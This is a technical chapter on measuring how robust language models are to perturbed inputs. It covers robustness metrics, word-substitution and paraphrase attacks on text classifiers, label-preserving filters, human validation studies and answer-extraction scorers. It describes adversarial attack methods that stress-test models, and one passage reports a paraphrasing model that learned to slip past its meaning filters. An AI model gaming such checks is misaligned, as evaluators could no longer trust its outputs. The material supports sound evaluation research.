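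Models differ in how much they vary between runs, so the control can also affect rankings. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports twenty runs of each of 507 unchanged business tasks. GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average success rate, at 58.31%, but second by the share of tasks it completed every time, at 46.89%. Kimi K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. In a test with twenty perturbations per task and no control, Kimi K3 would look very fragile even if the perturbations had no effect.

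### Perturbations made for one model or shared by all

An evaluator comparing models can search for damaging perturbations against each model or test every model on the same fixed set. Zhu and colleagues did both. The table shows the average PDR in percent for prompts altered by BertAttack. Each row is the model they made the prompts for, and each column is the model they tested.

| Prompts made for | Flan-T5-large | Flan-UL2 | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
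|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 21 | 11 | 18 | −139 |
| Flan-UL2 | 5 | 16 | 15 | −70 |
| ChatGPT | 5 | 8 | 34 | 8 |
| Vicuna | 5 | 3 | 6 | 84 |

Every model lost the most accuracy on the prompts made for it. The comparison understates this effect, because the transferred prompts were the most damaging ones for the model they were made for, while each model's result on its own prompts is an average over the full set.

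Results also varied widely when prompts made for one model were used on another. Vicuna's PDR on the prompts made for Flan-UL2 was −70%, with a standard deviation of 318 points, so its score rose sharply on some datasets. Low clean scores probably inflate this ratio, as with the −139% above.

The choice of prompts changes the comparison between models. Vicuna lost 84% and Flan-UL2 lost 16% on prompts made for each model. Both lost 8% on the prompts made for ChatGPT, although Vicuna's losses varied much more. A test that used only those prompts would miss most of Vicuna's fragility. It would also be unfair to ChatGPT, the only model whose errors guided the choice of prompts.

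Separate searches come closer to each model's worst case, but their results are comparable only if the search is equally thorough for each model. That is hard when queries to one model cost far more, as they did with GPT-4. A fixed set is cheaper and gives every model the same texts. The comparison is fairer if the set was built without using any model's errors, as with random typos or paraphrases written in advance.

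### Robust Pass, Robust Drop and Robust Relative

In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) developed worst-case measures for language models that write code. They altered the program's description, the function's name, or the syntax or layout of code the model had to complete. For each kind of change, they made s random versions of every problem. A generated program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, so the scorer does not have to interpret free text.

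The usual score for this task is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs is correct. For the robust version, the model writes n programs for each of the s versions of a problem. Let c be the number of values of i, from 1 to n, for which the i-th program is correct for every version. Then

Robust Pass_s@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

If the model writes only one program per version (n = k = 1), this is robust accuracy, the share of problems it solves in all s versions. The second measure is a PDR that uses this worst-case score:

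Robust Drop_s@k = (Pass@k − Robust Pass_s@k)/Pass@k.

Robust Relative also counts improvements. Let L be the number of problems that the model solves in the original form but fails in at least one altered version, and G the number that it fails in the original form but solves in at least one altered version. With N problems and one program per version,

Robust Relative_s@1 = (L + G)/N.

With n programs per version, l and g are the corresponding counts for a single problem, and

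Robust Relative_s@k = average over problems of 2 − C(n − l, k)/C(n, k) − C(n − g, k)/C(n, k).

In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews with one misspelt version each, 90 answers went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Robust Drop is then 6.7%, the same as the PDR, while Robust Relative is 12%.

Wang and colleagues tested models from 2022 and earlier, so the scores are of historical interest only. They changed each problem description in ten ways and made five random versions of each change. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 30.5% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval test set with the original descriptions, but only 12.8% in all 50 altered versions. Its Robust Drop was therefore 58%, and its Robust Relative was 35%.

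Changes to code syntax lowered performance more than changes to the description. The average Robust Drop across models was 73% for syntax changes and 61% for description changes on HumanEval, and 93% and 75% on a second test set, MBPP. The number of versions can't explain the difference, since there were only six kinds of syntax change, or 30 versions per problem.

For these results, Wang and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token at each step. Otherwise, random sampling would also affect Robust Pass. If a model had a 90% chance of solving every version of every problem, its Robust Pass with five versions would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is a Robust Drop of 34% even though the changes made no difference.

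Robust Drop also rose as Wang and colleagues increased s from 1 to 10, and they recommended five versions as a compromise between computation and thoroughness. *CodeFort* (2024) used ten, so its figures are not directly comparable with theirs. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) used five but also reported how often a model solved a smaller number of them. A score that requires four successes out of five, for example, is less sensitive to a single unlucky failure.

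### Worst-case results for free-text answers

Some recent studies also report worst cases for ordinary language tasks. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found that Llama-2-13b-chat's answers could score twice as high in quality for the best wording of a request as for the worst. Training on the worst wordings improved the model's worst-case win rate against other answers by only 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

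Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, with answers in free text. They report average accuracy over the wordings of a question, the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, and the share that it gets right in at least one. If answers are either right or wrong, the difference between the two shares equals Robust Relative, because both count the questions that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others.

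On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 94.0% with the original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings. For 15% of the questions, its answers to different wordings did not all receive the same label. Even if all of these were among the 94% it got right in the original wording, the remaining 79% would be right in every wording, so its robust accuracy over these wordings was at least 79%. The average alone does not show how far below 89.7% the robust accuracy could be.

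Two features of the design affect these worst-case figures. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that failed their checks of meaning, so some questions may have more wordings, and thus more chances to fail, than others. They also used deterministic settings so that differences between answers would reflect the wording. That should work for open models run locally, as Atil and colleagues got identical answers from Llama 3 8B on their own hardware with speed optimisations turned off. For GPT-4o and the other models available to Faghih and colleagues only through OpenAI's servers, they would need to repeat queries with the original wording to separate the effect of wording from variation between runs.

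## Does the perturbation leave the right answer unchanged?

Every formula for the accuracy drop marks the answer to a changed text against the label of the original. Write y(x) for the right answer to a text x, and let B(x) again be the set of permitted versions of x. The marking is sound only if

y(x′) = y(x) for every x′ in B(x).

This assumption is label preservation, and invalid perturbations are the ones that break it.

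### Same meaning and same label

Researchers usually defend the assumption by arguing that their perturbations keep the meaning of the text. This argument works only if the label depends on meaning alone. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the counterexample of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the right answer.

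Tests of grammaticality have the same problem. If a typo turns "She walks home" into "She walk home", the meaning is still clear, but the right answer changes from acceptable to unacceptable. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE collection by altering items from GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. They left out GLUE's grammaticality test because it had no well-defined automatic attacks. They also avoided adding stray text when the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, since the added text might make the meanings differ.

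Replacing a technical term can change the right answer even when the meaning stays the same. If "heart attack" replaces "myocardial infarction", a classifier that separates texts for doctors from texts for patients should answer differently. A word that looks like a synonym can also change the meaning. In a report on a drug trial, changing "a significant effect" to "an important effect" removes the statistical claim.

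A label can also stay correct when the meaning of a text changes. "The acting was terrible" and "The plot was terrible" are different complaints, but both are negative. Many such changes leave the sentiment label correct because it depends on the general drift of a text, whereas very few are safe in fact-checking. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, attacked classifiers that judge the credibility of claims and articles. One of their altered texts changed a professional athlete into "a professional maid", and another changed "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack". Small edits can just as easily change the right label when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is playing an instrument", but not "A man is playing a piano".

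Sometimes a perturbation changes the right answer, and a correct prediction is counted as an error. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from a task that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. One question, labelled "description", asks how to get free technical information on electric vehicles. An attack changed "How" to "When", and the classifier changed its answer to "number", the category that includes dates. That answer is correct for the new question, but it was counted as a successful attack. Another attack produced "What do the Japanese mean Japan?", which has no right answer.

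### What the automatic filters measure

Attack programs try far more changes than people could check, so they use automatic filters to discard the bad ones. Most of these filters don't directly measure whether the correct label has stayed the same.

The simplest compares words. A table assigns each word a list of numbers, its vector, and the program accepts a replacement if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

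cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 for vectors with the same direction. In ordinary tables "good" and "bad" are close together because they occur in similar sentences, so many synonym attacks use an adjusted table that pushes antonyms apart. The comparison still ignores the rest of the sentence. TextFooler, one of the word-replacement attacks that Zhu and colleagues used, changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". Both adjectives can mean "very large", but only one of them is praise here. In another review it turned a "riveting" and "romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "sappy motorbike".

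A second filter turns the original and perturbed texts into vectors and compares them. The resulting similarity scores correlate fairly well with human ratings. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* cites correlations of 0.78 for the encoder in TextFooler and 0.87 for one based on BERT. But each vector represents a whole text, so changing one decisive word in a long review may hardly affect it.

Averaging similarity scores over sentences makes a change in meaning harder to detect. Lewoniewski and colleagues scored their altered texts with BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity. They say it splits long texts into sentences and averages the scores. Their texts had six sentences on average. If an attack reverses the meaning of one of the six, and that sentence scores 0.2 while the others score 1, the average is still 0.87.

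Edit distance counts the letters or words that differ between the original and perturbed texts. Changing "The drug is now safe" to "The drug is not safe" takes one letter, while a faithful paraphrase may share almost no words with its original. Wang and colleagues discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words, but that limit still allows one changed word in a ten-word claim, which is enough to introduce a "not". Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, found no correlation between the number of changed words and how often readers gave a text its original label.

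Grammar checkers look for errors of form, and "Grease did include a soundtrack" contains none. Their results also differ from readers' judgments of what counts as an error. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts. Readers who saw the original alongside thought the changes had introduced errors in 40.6%.

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, designed a filter for the label itself. They trained a language model to fill gaps in texts of each class, then calculated how likely a new phrase would be in each class. Let L(b, y) be the likelihood of a phrase b in texts with label y. The filter accepts the phrase if

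L(b, y) / max L(b, y′) ≥ 1,

where y is the original label and the maximum is over all other labels y′. In one negative review the quality of the food had "plummeted". A rival attack, CLARE, changed the word to "soared", which reverses the complaint. The new attack, PLAT, wrote that the quality had "also somewhat plummeted", and the classifier still made an error. The weakness of this filter is that it is itself a kind of classifier. If it misreads the same unusual wordings as the classifier under test, it will discard valid perturbations that would have exposed a real fault.

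### Tighter thresholds, fewer successful attacks

A filter's threshold can determine almost the whole result. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* first had people judge the output of two synonym attacks. Ten paid raters scored 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and test set, using a scale from 1 to 5 for whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from the search by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

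To find thresholds that people would accept, they then had raters judge pairs of words at different levels of similarity, followed by whole texts at five levels of sentence similarity. Based on these ratings, they raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98 and added a grammar check, but kept the search the same. The table shows the results against classifiers built on BERT. Where people rated the texts, it also shows the average rating for preserved meaning.

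| Test set | Meaning, before | Meaning, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | | | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | | | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word filter caused most of the fall in the attack's success rate. Without it, the tightened attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts. When the sentence filter was removed instead, it succeeded on 23% to 45%. Removing the grammar check changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

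Some of the lost attacks were probably valid, because a strict threshold also rejects good synonyms. One lukewarm review calls a film "passable" for a date, and TextFooler changed the word to "presentable". The sentiment is arguably much the same, but the tightened attack found no acceptable change to this review. The two columns of success rates are better read as results for a loose and a strict set of perturbations. The classifiers' weakness to valid synonyms probably lies between the two rates.

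TextFooler's thresholds let through worse synonyms, which also explains why its published success rates were higher than those of the earlier search by Alzantot and colleagues. When both searches used the same filters on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the older one succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose thresholds and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

### What human readers found

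People can judge the label directly, and several teams have asked them to. The results range from about 10% of texts to over 90%.

| Study | What people judged | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Sentiment of altered film reviews | 92.3% of answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whether altered prompts were acceptable (100 prompts, five raters) | At least 85% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment of altered reviews | 71.9% of answers |
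| Lei and colleagues | Whether changes contradicted the sentiment | 77.1% (PLAT), 53.5% (MAYA), 49.8% (CLARE) |
| Asthana and colleagues | How abusive a comment was | About 81% |
| Asthana and colleagues | How positive a text was | About 50% |
| Roth and colleagues | Whether financial news kept its sentiment | 59% and 50%, for two attacks |
| Lewoniewski and colleagues | Whether the whole text kept its meaning | 11% |
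| Wang and colleagues | The label, with four of five readers agreeing on the original | About 10% |

The study by Dyrmishi and colleagues is the most informative because it includes a human baseline. They recruited 378 people and used nine word-replacement attacks on three sets of reviews. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts, and never saw two versions of the same review. Readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. Since they disagreed with about 11% of the labels on unaltered texts, the 28% disagreement on altered texts overstates how many the attacks made invalid.

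The two figures allow a rough estimate of the invalid share, v. If readers misjudge 11.22% of texts whatever the wording, and every invalid text has the opposite label, then

0.7186 = (1 − v) × 0.8878 + v × 0.1122,

which gives a v of about 22%. If the invalid texts have instead become unreadable and people guess, the last term is v × 0.5 and the answer is about 44%. The real share depends on how many texts of each sort there were.

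### Why the rates differ

Some of the spread comes from whether raters were asked about the label or the meaning. Lei and colleagues asked about both for the same 100 attacks on Yelp reviews, with six responses for each. Under 40% of the texts kept their meaning for each of the three attacks, although 77.1% of PLAT's kept their label. The 11% that Lewoniewski and colleagues report also measures meaning, but for whole texts of several sentences, where one bad sentence can make the whole text fail. Their automatic similarity scores for the same kind of output ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. When they read a sample of single changes themselves, they found that about half introduced false information, about a quarter negated the original and about 15% fully preserved it.

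Whether the label survives also depends on the task. Asthana and colleagues had five paid raters score each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5, and used the median to decide whether the label had survived. Between 80.7% and 81.3% of labels survived in the three sets of abusive comments, but only 48.3% to 52.4% in the three sentiment sets. One adjective can determine the sentiment of a short review, whereas an insult often stays insulting after a word changes. For example, an attack called IGA changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The rule was also strict, since a median at the exact midpoint counted as a lost label in five of the six sets.

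Even within one task, how often readers agree with the original label varies widely between attacks. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, they agreed with it for 55.4% of CLARE's texts and 87.5% of IGA's. The figure for CLARE is close to the 49.8% that Lei and colleagues found. But IGA's is much higher than the highest rate for any attack in the study by Asthana and colleagues, 73.9%, so an attack's rate in one study can't safely be assumed to hold in another.

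Wang and colleagues required four of five readers to choose the original label. If each reader had a 72% chance of doing so, independently and for every text, 57% of texts would pass, which is lower than 72% but still far above 10%. Their material was also harder, because it covered five tasks, one of them with three labels, and their pipeline selected texts that fooled several classifiers. Zhu and colleagues were checking instructions, where most words can change without changing the task, as when "Classify this review" becomes "Label this review".

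Roth and colleagues rightly point out that there is no standard way to measure these rates, so only comparisons within a study are very informative. Their check was small and used three of the paper's co-authors as raters, though they did not know which method had produced each text.

### How invalid items lower the score

Now let u be the share of invalid perturbations among all the perturbed items in a test. Take a task with two labels and assume that every invalid perturbation reverses the right answer. On those items an answer that is wrong for the new text matches the old label, and the test counts it as correct. Therefore

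perturbed accuracy = (1 − u) × (accuracy on valid items) + u × (error rate on invalid items),

where the error rate is measured against the new label. Suppose that a fifth of the items are invalid and the classifier is right about 90% of all texts, changed or not. The score is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The test reports a drop of 16 percentage points for a classifier that has lost no accuracy at all.

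If the true accuracy a is the same on all texts, the false drop is u(2a − 1). It grows with accuracy, so better classifiers look less robust. With u at 20%, a perfect classifier appears to lose 20 points, and one that is right 60% of the time appears to lose 4. The two classifiers still rank correctly by perturbed accuracy as long as u is below 50%, but the gap between them shrinks, in this case from 40 points to 24.

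On undecidable texts, a classifier that must choose one of two labels will match the old one about half the time, so the false drop in the same example is 8 points. A generative classifier might reply that the text makes no sense, which is the best available answer. If the scorer counts that reply as an error, the false drop rises to 18 points.

For two labels, an evaluator who knows u can recover the true accuracy as

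a = (P − u)/(1 − 2u),

where P is perturbed accuracy. The correction needs a good estimate of u. From a score of 74%, a u of 20% gives a true accuracy of 90%, but 15% gives 84% and 25% gives 98%.

Invalid perturbations lower worst-case scores more than average scores, because one invalid version is enough to make an item count as wrong. If each of ten versions of a review has an independent 5% chance of being invalid, a perfect classifier will have a robust accuracy of only about 60%.

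### Why searching for errors finds invalid items

Human studies of attacks mostly rate texts that have already fooled a classifier, so the shares they find invalid do not estimate u for a test made of random typos or prepared paraphrases. An attack's search keeps a change only if the classifier's answer no longer matches the old label. An accurate classifier seldom departs from the old label when the change is valid, but it usually does when the change is invalid, because a different answer is then correct.

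Let a again be the accuracy on all texts and u the invalid share of the changes that the search tries. The invalid share of the changes that it keeps is then

v = ua / [ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)].

When u is 5%, v is 32% for a classifier with 90% accuracy and 72% for one with 98% accuracy. A stronger classifier makes fewer real errors for the search to find, so a larger share of the search's successes come from changed labels. The formula assumes that changes are drawn independently, which is not true of a guided search, but guidance can increase that share further. A search that follows the classifier's scores towards "positive" can succeed by making the review itself more positive, which may change the right answer.

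Roth and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a perturbation can change the right answer. They trained a paraphrasing language model to produce paraphrases that a classifier gets wrong. They filtered the paraphrases for contradiction, similarity and acceptable grammar both before and after this training. Before the training, few paraphrases fooled the classifier, and all of those kept their true label. Afterward, successful attacks were several times more common, but only 59% kept their true label. The figure was 50% for the rival attack, which searches for changes to single words.

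During training, the model also found ways round the filters. For a review saying that a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye", it left out "fails to" in one paraphrase and wrote "fails to fail to hit" in another. The perfect result before training comes from only 18 original texts, so it does not show that ordinary paraphrases are always valid, but it does suggest that the pressure to cause errors did more harm than paraphrasing itself. This supports the design of Faghih and colleagues, who wrote their paraphrases in advance and discarded those that failed checks of meaning. People still need to check such paraphrases on tasks where one word can determine the answer.

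Attack success rates need a correction for the same reason. Suppose clean accuracy is 90%, an attack succeeds on half of the correctly labelled items, and readers reject 30% of its successes. Accuracy under attack is 45% by the usual count, but 58.5% if the rejected successes count as failures. The second figure may be too high, because the attack stopped at the first change that fooled the classifier and might have found a valid one if it had continued.

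### Relabelling, human baselines and disputed items

The most direct remedy is to have people label the changed texts and score the classifier against those labels. A classifier that calls the "enthusiastic" acting positive is then correct. The labelers should not see the original text, since they may use it to work out what a garbled word means. They also need an option for texts with no clear answer, or their guesses will be recorded as labels.

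A human baseline is useful even without new labels. If readers' accuracy falls 17 points on perturbed texts, as it did in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a similar drop for a classifier on the same texts does not indicate a special weakness. This comparison requires perturbations that were not selected for causing errors. That study included only successful attacks, so the attacked classifiers' accuracy on the altered texts was zero by design. Subtracting the human drop from the classifier's also assumes that people's extra mistakes come from perturbations that changed the correct label. If a typo makes a review tiring to read, people may misjudge it even though its correct label is unchanged.

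The third option is to drop the items that readers dispute, as Wang and colleagues did for the automatically altered texts in AdvGLUE. ELECTRA, a language model of the time, averaged 93.16 on GLUE but 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Wrong labels can't explain much of that loss after such a strict check. Some of the loss is due to how the items were chosen, since texts that had already fooled similar models were more likely to be included.

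After dropping items, the evaluator should calculate clean accuracy only on the originals of the items that remain, because if the changed reviews that survive are the clear-cut ones, their originals were probably easier than average too. Reporting how many items were dropped lets readers judge how closely the remaining test resembles the full one.

### Contrast sets

A classifier can also be too stable, keeping its old answer when an edit changes the right one. Tests of the accuracy drop can't reveal this fault because they aim to include only edits that leave the right answer unchanged. For example, a program that labels every review "positive" has an accuracy drop of zero.

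Contrast sets test whether a classifier changes its answer when the right answer changes. They pair each test item with a slightly edited version that has a different correct label. For example, "The film is never dull" might become "The film is never exciting". A useful score is the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both texts correctly. A classifier that gives both texts the same label gets the pair wrong, however high its ordinary accuracy.

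Invalid perturbations are in effect contrast items with the wrong label, so they reward this fault. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the perturbations are invalid, two classifiers could both be 90% accurate on the original texts. One reads the changes correctly and stays 90% accurate, while the other ignores them and repeats its first answers. Against the old labels, the first scores 74% and the second 90%, the reverse of their scores against the correct labels.

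## Turning a free-text answer into a label

An evaluator who has the correct label for every changed text still has to work out which label the model gave. Suppose the instruction is "Is this review positive or negative?" and the review is "This movie had terrible acting." The model replies, "Sure! The reviewer has nothing positive to say about the acting. The answer is negative." When someone misspells "terrible", the model replies, "The acting gets no praise at all." Both replies judge the review correctly, but scorers can treat them very differently.

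For this table, we assume that the model's reply to the clean review had a 4% chance of starting with "Positive" and a 3% chance of starting with "Negative", with most of the remaining probability on "Sure". For the misspelt review, the chances are 3% for "Positive" and 5% for "Negative". We also assume that the extraction model and the judge make no mistakes.

| Scorer | What it uses | Clean review | Misspelt review |
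|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Probability of each label | Positive | Negative |
| Constrained output | A reply restricted to the labels | Positive | Negative |
| Pattern "answer is ..." | The word after the phrase | Negative | No label |
| First label word | The first "positive" or "negative" | Positive | No label |
| Extraction model | The whole reply | Negative | Negative |
| LLM judge | The reply and the correct label | Correct | Correct |

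The model's written judgement on this item is the same with and without the typo, but log-likelihood scoring shows a gain from the typo and the "answer is" pattern shows a loss.

### Scorers that use probabilities

Log-likelihood scoring ignores the reply. It calculates how probable each label would be as a continuation of the prompt x. For a label made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, this is

log P(label | x) = Σ log p(wᵢ | x, w₁, ..., wᵢ₋₁),

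and the label with the highest value counts as the answer. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long labels are at a disadvantage. If the two tokens of "mostly negative" have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the label scores 0.10 and loses to "positive" at 0.12. Dividing the sum of logs by the number of tokens reverses the result, so the evaluator's choice of rule can decide the label.

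A version that needs less compute gives each label a letter and compares only the letters' probabilities as the first token of the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether this method gives the same answers as the models' written replies. They trained a classifier to label the written replies of six models and compared its labels with the first-token choices. On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, the two disagreed on 9% of questions for Mixtral 8x7b and 51% for Llama2-7b-Chat. Llama2-7b-Chat's accuracy was 41.0% when measured from its written answers and 34.9% when measured from first tokens. On questions about public issues, the disagreement reached 66%.

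These models are old, and the larger ones had fewer mismatches between the first-token choice and the written answer. Mismatches could still occur in any model that opens with a phrase such as "Sure", because the letter probabilities then describe a reply that the model was unlikely to give. Examples in the prompt can also distort these probabilities. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", first-token scoring picked C for Llama2-70b-Chat about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt instead had an instruction to start with a letter.

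The position of the answer within the reply also varies. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so they used the third token of its replies instead of the first. If a perturbation makes a model drop that opening, a scorer that always reads the third token will read the wrong one.

Constrained output makes the model write a label. At each step, software blocks every token that could not continue a permitted label, and the model chooses from the rest. If each label is a single token and the model takes the most probable one, the result is the same as comparing first-token probabilities. An evaluator can avoid the problem of the opening words by letting the model reason freely and constraining only the last line, but this still forces a label from a model that would otherwise have refused.

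### Scorers that read the reply

Most testing software looks for the answer with regular expressions, which are patterns such as "answer is" followed by a letter or label. Evaluators often try several in order. *ABCD* (2026) first looks for "answer is", then for "answer:", and later for the options anywhere in the reply. For most models, the first pattern matched over 95% of replies. Looser patterns find more answers but can also match words that weren't meant as an answer, like "positive" in "nothing positive to say". *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) notes this risk for its looser patterns on mathematics problems, although a manual check of every item found no such error.

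Pattern matching works better when models keep closely to a format. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues found that string matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of replies to opinion questions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports at least 98% for each model it tested, based on a manual check of 100 replies per model.

A scorer can also find the answer and then misread it. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a script for multilingual mathematics problems that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. The script would read the German "1.000", which means one thousand, as 1.

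Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. They told 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, then scored the replies by pattern matching. They compared these scores with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. The table shows some of the differences in accuracy, in percentage points. A minus sign means pattern matching gave the lower score.

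| Model and task | Answer not found | Answer found but misjudged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | −28.7 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 |
| Llama-3 1B, multiple choice | −2.6 | +1.7 | −0.9 |

Qwen-3 32B almost always followed the format but still lost 24 points, which lowered its average multiple-choice rank by about 18 places among the 36 models. An evaluator who checked only the share of unreadable replies would have missed this loss. The positive entry for Llama-3 1B means that the patterns accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones.

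A simple scorer can do better than a more elaborate one. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) compared trained classifiers with a simple rule on replies to three sets of questions, and the rule did better than the best classifier. The rule chooses the answer option with the largest share of its words in the reply. If no option matches or two tie, it returns no label.

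An extraction model is a language model that finds the answer in another model's reply. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained small models to do this. The extraction model receives the question, the permitted answers and the reply, and returns one of the permitted answers or "No valid answer". If the reply contains several candidate answers, the correct extraction is the one given after the reasoning, or "No valid answer" if there is no reasoning.

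Replies in which a model revises its answer are hard for an extraction model. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports one clear error in 100 extractions, where the extraction kept part of an answer that the model had revised later in its reply. The stated accuracy of 98–99% is less certain than it seems, because GPT-4o did the first check and people reviewed only the five replies it flagged and ten of the others.

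An LLM judge also receives the correct answer and returns a verdict, so it can score replies that contain no label word. Like any language model, it makes mistakes, and a program still has to read its verdict from text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked some judges for "True" or "False" and used others that give a score from 1 to 10, counting anything above 5 as correct. A verdict of "incorrect" doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong label or none.

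### A drop made by the scorer

The effect of such mistakes on accuracy depends on how often they happen to correct and to wrong answers. Let A be the model's true accuracy, s the share of its correct answers that the scorer recognises, and f the share of its wrong answers that the scorer accepts. Correct answers make up a share A of all replies and contribute sA to the measured score. Wrong answers make up 1 − A and contribute f(1 − A). Therefore

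measured accuracy = sA + f(1 − A).

Suppose the model classifies 90% of reviews correctly, with or without typos, and the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. If the scorer recognises 98% of the correct answers to clean reviews, the measured accuracy is 0.98 × 0.9, or 88.2%. If typos make the model phrase its answers less predictably and the scorer recognises only 90% of the correct ones, the measured accuracy is 81.0%. This is a drop of 7.2 percentage points and a PDR of 8.2%, although the model makes no more errors with typos than without them.

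When the true accuracy changes as well, the measured drop has three parts. Writing A′, s′ and f′ for the values on perturbed text,

drop = (s − f)(A − A′) + A′(s − s′) + (1 − A′)(f − f′).

The first term is the true drop, scaled down by the scorer's mistakes. The other two are zero unless the scorer does better or worse on the perturbed replies than on the original ones. If true accuracy in the example also fell from 90% to 85%, the measured drop would be 11.7 points, of which 4.9 come from the model and 6.8 from the scorer.

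A scorer does less harm if it is equally bad on both sets of replies. If it never accepts a wrong answer and s stays the same, s cancels out of the PDR, while the absolute drop is multiplied by s. But the measured accuracies can still be far too low. Yu and colleagues scored Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the patterns of three testing programs and got 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%. Their own extraction model gave 80.2%. If that is close to the truth, the third program recognised at most about 3% of the correct answers.

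With two labels, a scorer that mistakes a share m of the labels for the opposite label has s = 1 − m and f = m. The measured accuracy is then (1 − m)A + m(1 − A), which has the same form as the score when a share m of the perturbations is invalid. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the scorer misread a label or the perturbation reversed the right answer.

There is some evidence that s depends on how the model phrases its answers. Yu and colleagues tested LM Eval Harness, a popular program for evaluating language models, on two sets of replies. It extracted the answer correctly from 81% of replies when the prompts included an instruction to end with "The answer is", and from 68% when they did not. The tasks also differed between the sets, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Nearly all of the fall came from mathematics (75% to 21%) and lettered options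 (85% to 66%). For tasks such as sentiment, where the options are category names, the figure rose from 82% to 84%. This suggests that ordinary text classification is less sensitive to phrasing than mathematics, at least when the labels are distinctive words.

Extraction accuracy differs from s. In the set without the fixed ending, LM Eval Harness extracted the right category name from 84% of replies but gave the right verdict on 97.5%. If the program fails to extract a wrong answer, its verdict is still right, because the reply counts as wrong either way. Most of its extraction mistakes must therefore have been on replies without a correct answer. Only the verdicts matter for measuring accuracy, though Yu and colleagues take the gap between the two figures as a sign of unreliability.

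To estimate s and f, people have to mark which replies in a sample are correct. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes such a check, in which an annotator marked 100 replies from each of three models on each of four tasks. It reports correlations between the human marks and each scorer's marks. A correlation combines the two kinds of mistake in one number, but the formula needs s and f separately. If a model is right 90% of the time, 100 replies include only about ten wrong ones from which to estimate f. For a robustness test, the sample must also include replies to perturbed text, because clean replies alone can't show whether s has changed.

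Given good estimates, true accuracy is

A = (measured accuracy − f)/(s − f).

In the example this turns both 88.2% and 81.0% back into 90%.

### Replies without a label

Some replies can't be turned into a single label because they are refusals or questions, contain two labels, or reach the token limit before the reasoning is finished. In the replies that Stroligo and colleagues collected, the share without exactly one valid answer was 3% for school science questions, 10% for a personality questionnaire and 22% for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One reply to the questionnaire was "1. sometimes", although option 1 was "never or seldom" and "sometimes" was option 3.

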